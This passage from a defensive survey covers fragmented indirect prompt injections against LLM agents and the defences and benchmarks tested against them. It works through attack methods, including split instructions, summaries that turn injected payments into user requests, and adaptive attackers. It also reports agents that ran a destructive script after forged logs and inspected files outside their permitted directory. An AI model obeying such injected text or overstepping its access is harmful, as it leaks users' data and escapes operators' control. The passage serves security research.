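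Later adaptive tests support this general approach. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) cites AutoDojo, an adaptive evaluation in which system-level defences were more robust than other kinds. These defences limit what the agent can do instead of trying to recognise attacks. But AgentDojo was not designed to test fragmented injections, so the case for using labels against them rests mainly on the combination rule rather than measured results.

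### Checking where each value came from

ROPE, by Ma and colleagues, lets the agent choose its own steps but checks the source of every sensitive value, such as a payment recipient. The trusted sources are the user's request and verified identity, an authenticated source that the request names, and protected records of the user's own actions.

Before the task begins, ROPE uses a model called the router, which reads only trusted input, to decide which origins may supply each sensitive parameter. Ordinary code then checks that the proposed value appears in full in a text from one of those origins. In the supplier example, the archive address appears only in the calendar note, so ROPE would block the email. If the employee had said to follow Priya's message about where to send the summary, ROPE could accept an address from Priya's authenticated email, but not from a text that claimed to be from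 her.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark of agent tasks, ROPE reduced the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent from 49.6% to 0.3%. When no attack was present, it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 46.7% to 36.7%. With three other system-level defences, DRIFT, PFI and Progent, the agent completed only 18.3%, 15.0% and 6.7% of tasks.

ROPE protects only the parameters the operator has marked as sensitive. In the supplier example, if the email had an authorised recipient and attachments weren't marked as sensitive, the wiki page could still cause the agent to attach the annex. ROPE also doesn't cover harm done without a tool call, such as a misleading answer to the user.

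*PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) combines a graph of data sources with a separate permission check. Before each tool call, PACE matches the arguments against values the agent has already encountered and links the matches in the graph. If the call could let untrusted or protected data reach an unsafe effect, PACE proposes a way to cut the path, such as blocking the call. It also checks the call's effects against permissions derived from the user's request.

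PACE detects encoded copies of protected data by searching for known values under several encodings. The search misses paraphrases, translations and values split into pieces, so it could miss an agent leaking prices a few digits at a time. Splitting the leaked data in this way is a different problem from an attacker splitting the instructions.

Li and colleagues compared PACE with other defences on eight benchmarks. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied in 14, and it lowered utility by at most three percentage points. An adaptive attacker failed on all 30 targets outside the user's authorisation, although with so few targets the true success rate could be as high as 9.5%. Most of the security came from the permission check. The tested version could restore an authorised call after the path check had proposed blocking it, so the experiments didn't test PACE's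 strictest guarantee.

Two defences from 2025 also analyse how actions depend on one another. IPIGuard, which Zhang and colleagues cite, uses a graph of dependencies between tools. If a system finalises such a graph before the agent reads outside text, injected fragments can't add a connection, though they may still change a value passed along an existing one. AgentArmor applies program analysis to the record of an agent's run.

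### Confining what the agent can reach

A system can also limit permissions according to everyone who contributed to the agent's context. In *Conflux* (2026), an action is allowed only if every recorded contributor may take it:

Permitted(X) = {a : every contributor in X may do a}.

If the employee is allowed to email the price annex to a partner but the author of the calendar note is not, an agent that has read the note can't send the annex. Each extra contributor can only reduce what the agent may do, so planting more fragments never gives the attacker new permissions. Conflux includes a proof that no rule using the same information can allow more actions without letting some contributor exceed their permissions. The guarantee holds only if the system records every contributor accurately.

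Reachability analysis works out what the agent could do with the data and tools it now has. After reading the wiki page, the office agent has a reason to fetch the annex, and after reading the calendar note it also has an outside address. If it can still send email, it could now leak the annex. The system can prevent this by removing either the email tool or access to the annex, even though each is harmless alone. In August 2026, Xiong, Karanjai and colleagues published *Reachability-Based Capability Confinement for LLM Agents under Indirect Prompt Injection*, which *guardscope* (2026) cites. The approach suits observations that are harmful only in combination, because it checks what they make possible and doesn't need to find anything suspicious in either text.

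*Unsafe Only in Combination* applies similar reasoning to an untrusted message, a private database and a tool that sends data out. Each may be useful alone, but together they make a leak possible. The paper proposes a shield that represents each dangerous combination as a weighted link among several capabilities.

Removing a tool may not remove a capability, because another tool may also provide it. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) examined a coding agent's tools in a single session. The shell, which runs arbitrary commands, could by itself produce 5 of the 10 types of effect in the study. An agent that kept the shell could therefore still produce any of those five effects after losing every specialised tool for it.

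*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system that fixes a coding agent's permissions before the agent reads the contents of any file. A model predicts the necessary permissions from the user's request and the file names, and CapScope then gives each sub-agent only the permissions its part of the task needs. For example, a sub-agent that reads planted text in a test's output might be able to run tests but not edit source code.

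The injected effect occurred in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 under three less restrictive arrangements. CapScope completed 68 repairs, and the others completed 68 to 72. CapScope can't stop an injection from misusing a permission the sub-agent already has.

### Trusting the wrong source

Labels provide little protection against malicious text that the system has marked as trusted. Chang and colleagues give the example of an email asking for details of a share offering, which might be legitimate if a colleague sent it and an attack if someone else did. Labels can separate insiders from outsiders, but the system still needs judgement to deal with a dishonest colleague or a mislabelled source.

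A common mistake is to label the tool instead of the text. *Agenra* (2026) notes that a trusted search tool can still return text that an attacker wrote. ROPE labels parts of a tool's output separately, so an email's verified sender can be marked as trusted without marking the body as trusted. In the supplier example, the company may run the calendar itself without having written every note.

### Summaries and memory

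A long task can produce more text than a model can read at once. The agent's harness then has a model summarise the earlier conversation, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from the summary. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the harness inserted the summary as a user message, even though the summary could contain text from documents and attackers.

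This affects defences such as Progent, which uses the latest user message to decide what the agent may do. In one case, a user asked about spending in March, and the agent found a transaction record containing an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocked the transfer. The summary then listed the payment as unfinished work. Progent treated the summary as the user's request and allowed a transfer to the attacker's account.

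Planted facts led to unsafe policies even when a stronger model wrote the summary. In another test, the user named a payee and later asked the agent to pay the rent, but an attacker's notice presented a different account number as ordinary information. Policies derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

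A summary could also combine the attacker's fragments into one rule. It might state that final supplier summaries include the price annex and go to the archive address, without mentioning that these instructions came from two untrusted texts. An authoriser might then mistake the combined rule for the employee's instruction.

Fei and colleagues prove that better summarising can't fully solve the problem. If an authoriser sees only text, with no reliable record of who wrote it, its refusal rate for forged records can exceed its refusal rate for genuine ones by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of forged and genuine records. The same limit applies to a per-item detector.

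Their solution gives the agent the summary but derives permissions only from the user's original messages and any tool outputs that the operator trusts. The system authenticates each message when it arrives, copies it unchanged through compaction, and checks that none is missing or out of order. If a check fails, the agent receives no permissions. No attack succeeded in 40 episodes with this defence, and eight adaptive attacks also failed. Telling the summariser to omit identifiers such as account numbers was much less effective because the attacker's transfer was still permitted in 41% of banking episodes.

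Long-term memory can also lose the labels that record where information came from. Chang and colleagues warn that a malicious rule from an untrusted document may return in a later session as trusted guidance. Saving the label with the rule would prevent this. *PerMIT* (2026) also divides access to memory between two parts of the agent. The part that can use tools reads only endorsed entries, while a quarantined part can read everything but has no tools.

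### Permitted actions and tired users

An attacker can also leave the action unchanged and corrupt its contents. In an example from *APEX* (2026), a user authorises an agent to answer an email using the earlier messages in the thread, and an attacker controls what the reply says. The user authorised both the recipient and the use of the thread, so checking permissions doesn't reveal the harm. FIDES has the same limitation if its policy allows an email's body to contain untrusted text.

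Asking the user to confirm uncertain actions leaves the decision to someone who may not read carefully. Costa and colleagues warn that repeated requests cause confirmation fatigue and give attackers an opportunity for social engineering.

An approval can also be worded too broadly. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, and the system allows the agent's next use of the email tool. An injection uses that permission to send private data instead, and the system blocks Alice's real reply. Approving the exact recipient and contents prevents the substitution.

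### Fixed limits or judgement

The case for fixed limits is strongest against attackers who can keep revising their text. Dongol cites work in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and argues that a benchmark can't show that no attack will succeed. Rephrasing doesn't help an attacker get past a rule that ignores wording. This matters even more for fragmented injections, whose texts may contain nothing a detector would recognise.

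But many tasks require an agent to follow instructions in outside text. For example, a website may tell the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. *RAISED* (2026) uses this example to show why an agent would fail if it ignored all instructions in tool outputs. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a similar objection to defences that separate data from instructions.

Rigid permissions reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete. When Fei and colleagues fixed Progent's policy at the first request of a session, the agent completed 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% when they derived a new policy for each request.

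*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes a compromise in which outside data may supply details for an authorised task but not add recipients, operations or effects. This would stop the supplier attack, but it would also stop an agent from following a genuine archive rule that the employee forgot to mention.

Some systems combine fixed rules with judgement. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which is unrelated to AgentSentry, uses a graph of where each argument came from to allow or block clear cases, and sends ambiguous ones to a language model. That model may read untrusted text, so an attacker can try to influence it. ROPE's router also uses judgement, but reads only trusted input. It can decide whose instructions the user meant the agent to follow, but not whether those instructions are sensible.

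Fixed limits therefore seem the better basis for actions with serious consequences, provided the user or operator can say in advance which sources may control them. Fei and colleagues show that when the user leaves a value to a document, even perfect records of the user's words aren't enough. The system must also authenticate the document's source. In the supplier example, the company would have to control who can edit the archive rule and label that page as trusted. The agent could then follow the genuine rule without accepting a note that imitates it.

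## How defences are tested against fragmented injections

Most published figures for injection defences come from tests in which one text contains the whole attack. These tests don't measure how well defences work when an attack is split between texts, such as a wiki page and a calendar note. A suitable test is hard to build because a benchmark can spread an attack over several texts without fragmenting it, and a defence can score well by preventing the agent from doing any work.

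### What a sound test needs

Testers first have to show that no fragment works alone and that the fragments work together. Lee and colleagues instructed the model that divided their objectives to meet both conditions, but a model may not follow its instructions. Running the agent is a more reliable check. For the supplier example, testers would run it with neither text, with each text alone and with both, and keep the case only if the price annex leaves the company when both texts are present and in no other run. With more than two fragments, testers can leave out one at a time instead of testing every combination, provided that adding a fragment never makes the attack less likely to work.

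One run per condition is too few, because an agent's behaviour varies between runs. To be 95% confident that the wiki page alone succeeds less than 5% of the time, testers need 59 runs without a success. They also need a version of each attack with the whole objective in one item. Otherwise they can't tell whether an attack got through because it was split or because the detector was weak.

The harmless cases should also require the agent to combine sources, as it would if the wiki rule and the archive address were both genuine. If every harmless task needs only one source, a defence that stops the agent from combining sources will seem to have no drawbacks.

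Scores should be based on the number of attacks a detector catches, not the number of fragments it flags. Suppose a test has 100 attacks with two fragments each, and a detector flags 100 of the 200 fragments. Its recall per fragment is 50%, but the number of attacks it catches depends on which fragments it flags.

| Where the 100 flags fall | Recall per item | Recall per attack |
|---|---|---|
| One fragment of every attack | 50% | 100% |
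| Both fragments of half the attacks | 50% | 50% |

For the same reason, testers should count false alarms per task, not per item.

A flag should count as a detection only if it comes before the harmful effect, so testers have to record when each occurs. It also helps to record how far each attack got. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) notes that several earlier benchmarks score attacks mainly as successes or failures. Such a score does not distinguish an agent that never found the second fragment from one that found both and refused.

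### What existing benchmarks cover

Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks using their taxonomy of nine binary dimensions. Most of the benchmarks concentrate on attacks with a single visible, readable and unconditional payload. Multi-payload attacks come mainly from one specialised benchmark, StepJack. A benchmark can contain many attacks but little variety. LLMail-Inject, for example, has 208,095 distinct attack texts built around only four scenarios.

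The researchers then checked which properties occur together. Nine dimensions form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 144 combinations. Nineteen of these appear in none of the nine benchmarks. Most of the missing combinations pair two less common properties, such as being multi-payload, hidden, conditional or designed to change the agent's memory. Of the 36 combinations of this kind, 15 are untested (42%), compared with 4 of the other 108 (4%).

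Even this measure overstates coverage, because one example in one benchmark is enough to cover a combination, and covering pairs shows little about coverage of the 512 ways of setting all nine dimensions. StepJack's agents work through generic screen actions, so Chang and colleagues couldn't classify whether its attacks change which actions an agent takes or only the content of those actions. The distinction matters for choosing a defence, since a fixed plan can prevent added actions but not a false figure in a report.

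Testers can easily fill some gaps, for example by encoding an existing attack in Base64 and leaving the rest of the benchmark unchanged. But multi-payload attacks usually require changing the agent's environment or how the benchmark is built, which may explain why they are rare.

Other recent tests also use one injection at a time. *AgentCanary* (2026) has 181 indirect injection tasks, each with the payload in one file, message or other carrier. *LivePI* (2026) defines each case by one place for the injected text, one technique and one malicious goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition with 41 scenarios. The organisers marked a single injection point in each scenario, so contestants couldn't divide an attack among several items.

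### Forty variants that a standard test missed

Chang and colleagues also tested whether filling gaps in coverage changes the results. They took 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, paired each with a randomly chosen attack, and had GPT-5.6-Terra rewrite the attacks so that each depended on a condition, concerned the same topic as the user's task, and changed only the content of an action. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna.

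None of the 40 original attacks succeeded, with or without a defence. Against the undefended agent, 17.5% of the variants succeeded. CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before it reads outside text, reduced this to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With MELON, 20% of the variants succeeded. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request masked, and a conditional injection may stay inactive in that rerun because its condition is never met.

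Two other defences each allowed 7.5% of the variants to succeed, so attack success rates alone don't distinguish them. However, the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, and 40% with a DeBERTa classifier.

With only 40 cases, the difference between the eight attacks that MELON let through and the seven that succeeded against the undefended agent is too small to show that MELON makes an agent less safe. The contrast between the original attacks and the variants is stronger, since none of the original attacks succeeded and seven of the variants did.

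The researchers chose variants with properties they could add without changing how AgentDojo delivers text. Splitting an attack would have required such a change, so CaMeL's 2.5% does not measure how well it stops fragmented injections. The experiment does give a reason to distrust extrapolation from standard attacks to fragmented ones, because a few changes to the attacks exposed weaknesses that the standard cases had not revealed.

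### StepJack and Conartist

BorealisAI's *StepJack* comes closest to a benchmark for fragmented injections. It runs in the sandbox that Liao, Jones and colleagues built for *RedTeamCUA* (2025), where an agent controls a computer and works across websites and the operating system. Chang and colleagues describe StepJack's attacks as spread across several pieces of outside content that take effect only when the agent processes them together.

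StepJack's full title describes its attacks as "multi-step", but an attack can have several steps without being split across pages. Anyone using the benchmark to evaluate a check that reads pages together should therefore remove one page at a time and keep only the attacks that fail whenever any page is missing.

Rong, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conartist* that an attack sequence prepared in advance can fail when the agent stops to check something suspicious. Their adaptive attacker first studies a comparable agent in a controlled setting, where it can observe the agent's actions and refusals. It then uses what it learned to attack the victim, whose actions it can't see. This limit is realistic because an outsider can buy or download the same agent but can't watch someone else's session.

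The researchers built ClawBench around OpenClaw, an open-source agent. ClawBench has 80 user tasks in 11 scenarios and 576 attack cases, with 40 tools and simulated outside services. Software evaluates each attack using snapshots of the environment's state. The experiments covered five models and also included the Reddit tasks from RedTeamCUA.

| Attack success rate | Conartist | Strongest competing attack |
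|---|---|---|
| ClawBench | 32.1% | 17.7% |
| RedTeamCUA, Reddit tasks | 66.7% | 37.5% |

Conartist's attacks unfold over several steps of the agent's work, but the benchmark doesn't require the malicious objective to be divided among sources. In one of the paper's examples that did depend on several texts, an agent refused to run a destructive script unrelated to its task, then ran it after a false log entry and a project file made the script look like a necessary repair. Checking the script alone could still have revealed the danger, since the destructive commands were in that file.

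Testers should monitor what an agent does in response to an attack, as well as whether the attack succeeds. In another example, the agent was asked to send files to a suspicious service. It refused, but only after inspecting processes and source code outside the directory it had permission to use. If testers had recorded only the refusal, they would have counted this as a complete success.

### Complete instructions in several places

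*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for finding injections before an agent goes into use. The tool writes ordinary-looking user requests that lead the agent to open its mailbox, calendar or other sources, then examines what the agent retrieved and did. When the tool finds an injection, it temporarily blocks that injection and searches for others.

The PI-Hunter evaluation has four settings, which combine one or several compromised sources with one or several injected instructions. In the setting with several of both, each instruction is a separate malicious payload, so an agent that reads only one of the sources can still obey the instruction there. The settings therefore measure whether PI-Hunter finds several attacks, not whether it recognises one attack spread over several texts.

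PI-Hunter's recall is the share of payloads it recovers exactly. With an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the strongest attack on AgentDojo, it recovered 82% of payloads, compared with 44% for a simulated user who explored the agent freely. To find a fragmented injection, it would have to notice that two ordinary texts combine into something harmful, and exact matching gives no credit for that.

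PI-Hunter's blocking step might even make the other fragments of an attack harder to find. If it happened to block the calendar note, the supplier attack would stop working, and further runs would not reveal that the wiki page was part of it. That would protect the agent for the moment, but the attacker could plant a new calendar note and reuse the wiki page.

### Pieces scattered through one text

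*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares defences under common conditions. Its adaptive attack can rewrite an injection using ten strategies, including "Fragmented Injection", which scatters notes through a document so that together they encode the injected task. All the pieces are in one context, so a detector that reads the whole document sees the whole attack. The strategy therefore tests whether a defence can recognise an instruction that has been broken up, but not whether checking documents or tool outputs separately would miss an instruction split across them.

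PIArena's main results also combine all ten strategies. The attack tries one strategy after another and stops at its first success, so many successful attacks may never have used the fragmented one. The table compares a plain injected instruction with this adaptive attack. The results are averaged over 13 datasets, and the target is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model.

| Defence | Plain instruction succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Average utility score without an attack |
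|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 99% | 74% |
| PISanitizer | 11% | 86% | 74% |
| PromptArmor | 50% | 92% | 74% |
| DataFilter | 37% | 58% | 63% |
| SecAlign++ | 4% | 21% | 58% |
| AttentionTracker | 0% | 1% | 15% |

PISanitizer looks excellent against plain instructions but nearly useless once the attacker can respond to it. AttentionTracker blocks almost everything, including most legitimate work. DataFilter's 37% is far above the roughly 2% its designers reported on other benchmarks, so results can vary widely between tests even for complete instructions.

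Another PIArena experiment is more relevant to fragments that contain no commands. The researchers planted false information in documents for a question-answering task, without necessarily including any instruction. The attack succeeded 81% of the time with no defence, and at least 58% of the time against six of the eight defences. Only AttentionTracker nearly eliminated the attack, but it also reduced the utility score to zero on the same dataset when there was no attack. A fragment like the wiki page has a different purpose from a false answer, but it contains equally little for an instruction detector to find.

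### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Researchers recognised the weakness of fixed tests before most of these benchmarks existed. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, March 2025) tested eight defences with attacks revised against each one. The attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. The share of attacks caught by one trained detector fell from 61% to between 1% and 10%, depending on the agent. However, the agents ran on two small models that are now old, the attackers had full access to the models and defences, and each attack was complete in one text, so the results are mainly evidence about how to test defences.

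Current agents resist fixed attacks much better than older ones. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reports that the high success rates in recent papers, between 42% and 98%, come mostly from retired models and from the most vulnerable model each paper tested. In its own tests, none of 140 hand-written multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below about 2%.

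Hand-written attacks never succeeded in tests on two agents, but an attacker who learns from failures might do better. Xiong, He and colleagues tested such an attacker in *SIR*, on 50 RedTeamCUA tasks with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent. The automated attacker succeeded on 8% of tasks with no feedback, and on 14%, 20% and 28% after one, two and three rounds of learning from the agent's refusals. The hand-written attacks were tested on different agents, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but the rise from 8% to 28% was measured on one agent and one set of tasks.

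An adaptive test of fragmented injections should let the attacker revise both how the objective is divided and how each fragment is worded. It should also allow the same number of attempts with the complete instruction, as Lee and colleagues did. Their agents had no added defences, and the 3,112-action benchmark by Liu and colleagues excludes attacks that only split an instruction. Joint checks have therefore not yet been tested against an attacker who knows how they work and can rearrange the fragments in response.

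### When several defences run together

A company is unlikely to rely on one defence, so testers also need to evaluate the combination it will use. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranged 13 defences into 65 ordered stacks of one to four and compared them with an undefended agent, mainly on AgentDojo. The study took 26,222 runs.

The table compares two of the stacks. The shorter one marks the boundaries of outside text and restricts which tools the agent can use. The longer one marks outside text, cleans it with two tools, and checks each proposed tool call against the user's task. The researchers wrote the "tailored" attacks for the complete stack.

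| | Two defences | Four defences |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed | 77.5% | 5.0% |
| Fixed attacks that succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Tailored attacks that succeeded | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Tailored attack succeeded, or the agent changed anything outside | 31.0% | 39.0% |
| The same measure with the defences removed | 39.0% | 41.0% |

The agent with the longer defence stack completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks, so its perfect score against fixed attacks may reflect how rarely it acted. Against tailored attacks, the longer stack was no safer than the shorter one.

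The measure behind the 39.0% and 31.0% is too broad to show that adding defences caused more harm, because it counts every run in which the agent sent a message, changed a file or made a booking, even when the user had asked for it. Each stack also faced its own set of attacks, with 100 runs per stack, so the eight-point gap could be due to chance. The experiment does show that more defences don't necessarily give more protection. An automated search provided only weak evidence that a stack can create a weakness of its own, as one attack out of ten worked against the four defences but failed when the researchers replayed it on the undefended agent.

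The researchers attributed 30 of the longer stack's 38 failures on harmless tasks to interactions between defences, and six to a defence that failed in the same way when used alone. Keeping a record of where cleaned text came from raised the completion rate from 5% to 35%, and none of the fixed attacks succeeded.

One failure is especially relevant to fragmented injections. A user asked the agent to post a message in the Slack channel with the most members. The agent listed the channels, read four membership lists and chose the right channel. The action checker blocked the message because it hadn't received the results of those five reads and couldn't verify the choice. When the researchers passed the results on, the checker allowed the message in three repeated runs. When they withheld the membership lists, it blocked the message again. The checker also wrongly blocked the message when it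 ran without the other defences.

A test of fragmented injections needs harmless tasks in which the right action follows only from several sources together. A checker without access to those sources will block legitimate combinations and lack the evidence to explain malicious ones. Putting a joint check after a tool that rewrites or deletes text could cause the same problem.

### Why nobody knows how common these attacks are

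Benchmarks measure how well attacks work but not how often attackers try them. The largest search for real injections, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of a public web crawl from October 2025. The researchers searched every page for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as different ways of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions. They then checked the matches by hand, using software to group similar ones.

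This method found 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight of every million pages searched. Searches of two other indexes, which list devices and services connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections. The researchers considered machine-learning detectors but judged them too expensive for more than a billion pages.

A phrase search can find only injections that use the listed phrases or close variants. The supplier texts contain none, so the search would miss both. If one fragment contained such a phrase, the researchers would have reviewed it with up to 1,000 characters of context from its own page and would probably have counted it as an ordinary injection. They report that 99% of the injections they found try to override the model's task directly. That figure partly reflects the search terms, so it doesn't show that attackers rarely use other methods.

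Sampling half of the crawl further reduces the chance of capturing a complete attack. If each page independently had a 50% chance of being included, the sample would contain both halves of a two-page attack only a quarter of the time. The crawl also can't include private mailboxes, calendars and company wikis, where an attack on an office agent would most likely be.

Comparing pages with each other wouldn't solve the problem at this scale, because the 1.2 billion pages form about 720 quadrillion pairs. A check that flagged one harmless pair in a billion would produce about 720 million false alarms.

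The records of deployed agents are a more promising place to look. An investigator could start from actions that users reported or an auditor blocked, then trace which outside texts each action depended on. This would limit the search to texts that one agent read during one task or saved from earlier tasks. This method would count only attacks that produced a suspicious action, and it would work only where operators keep those records along with the source of each text.
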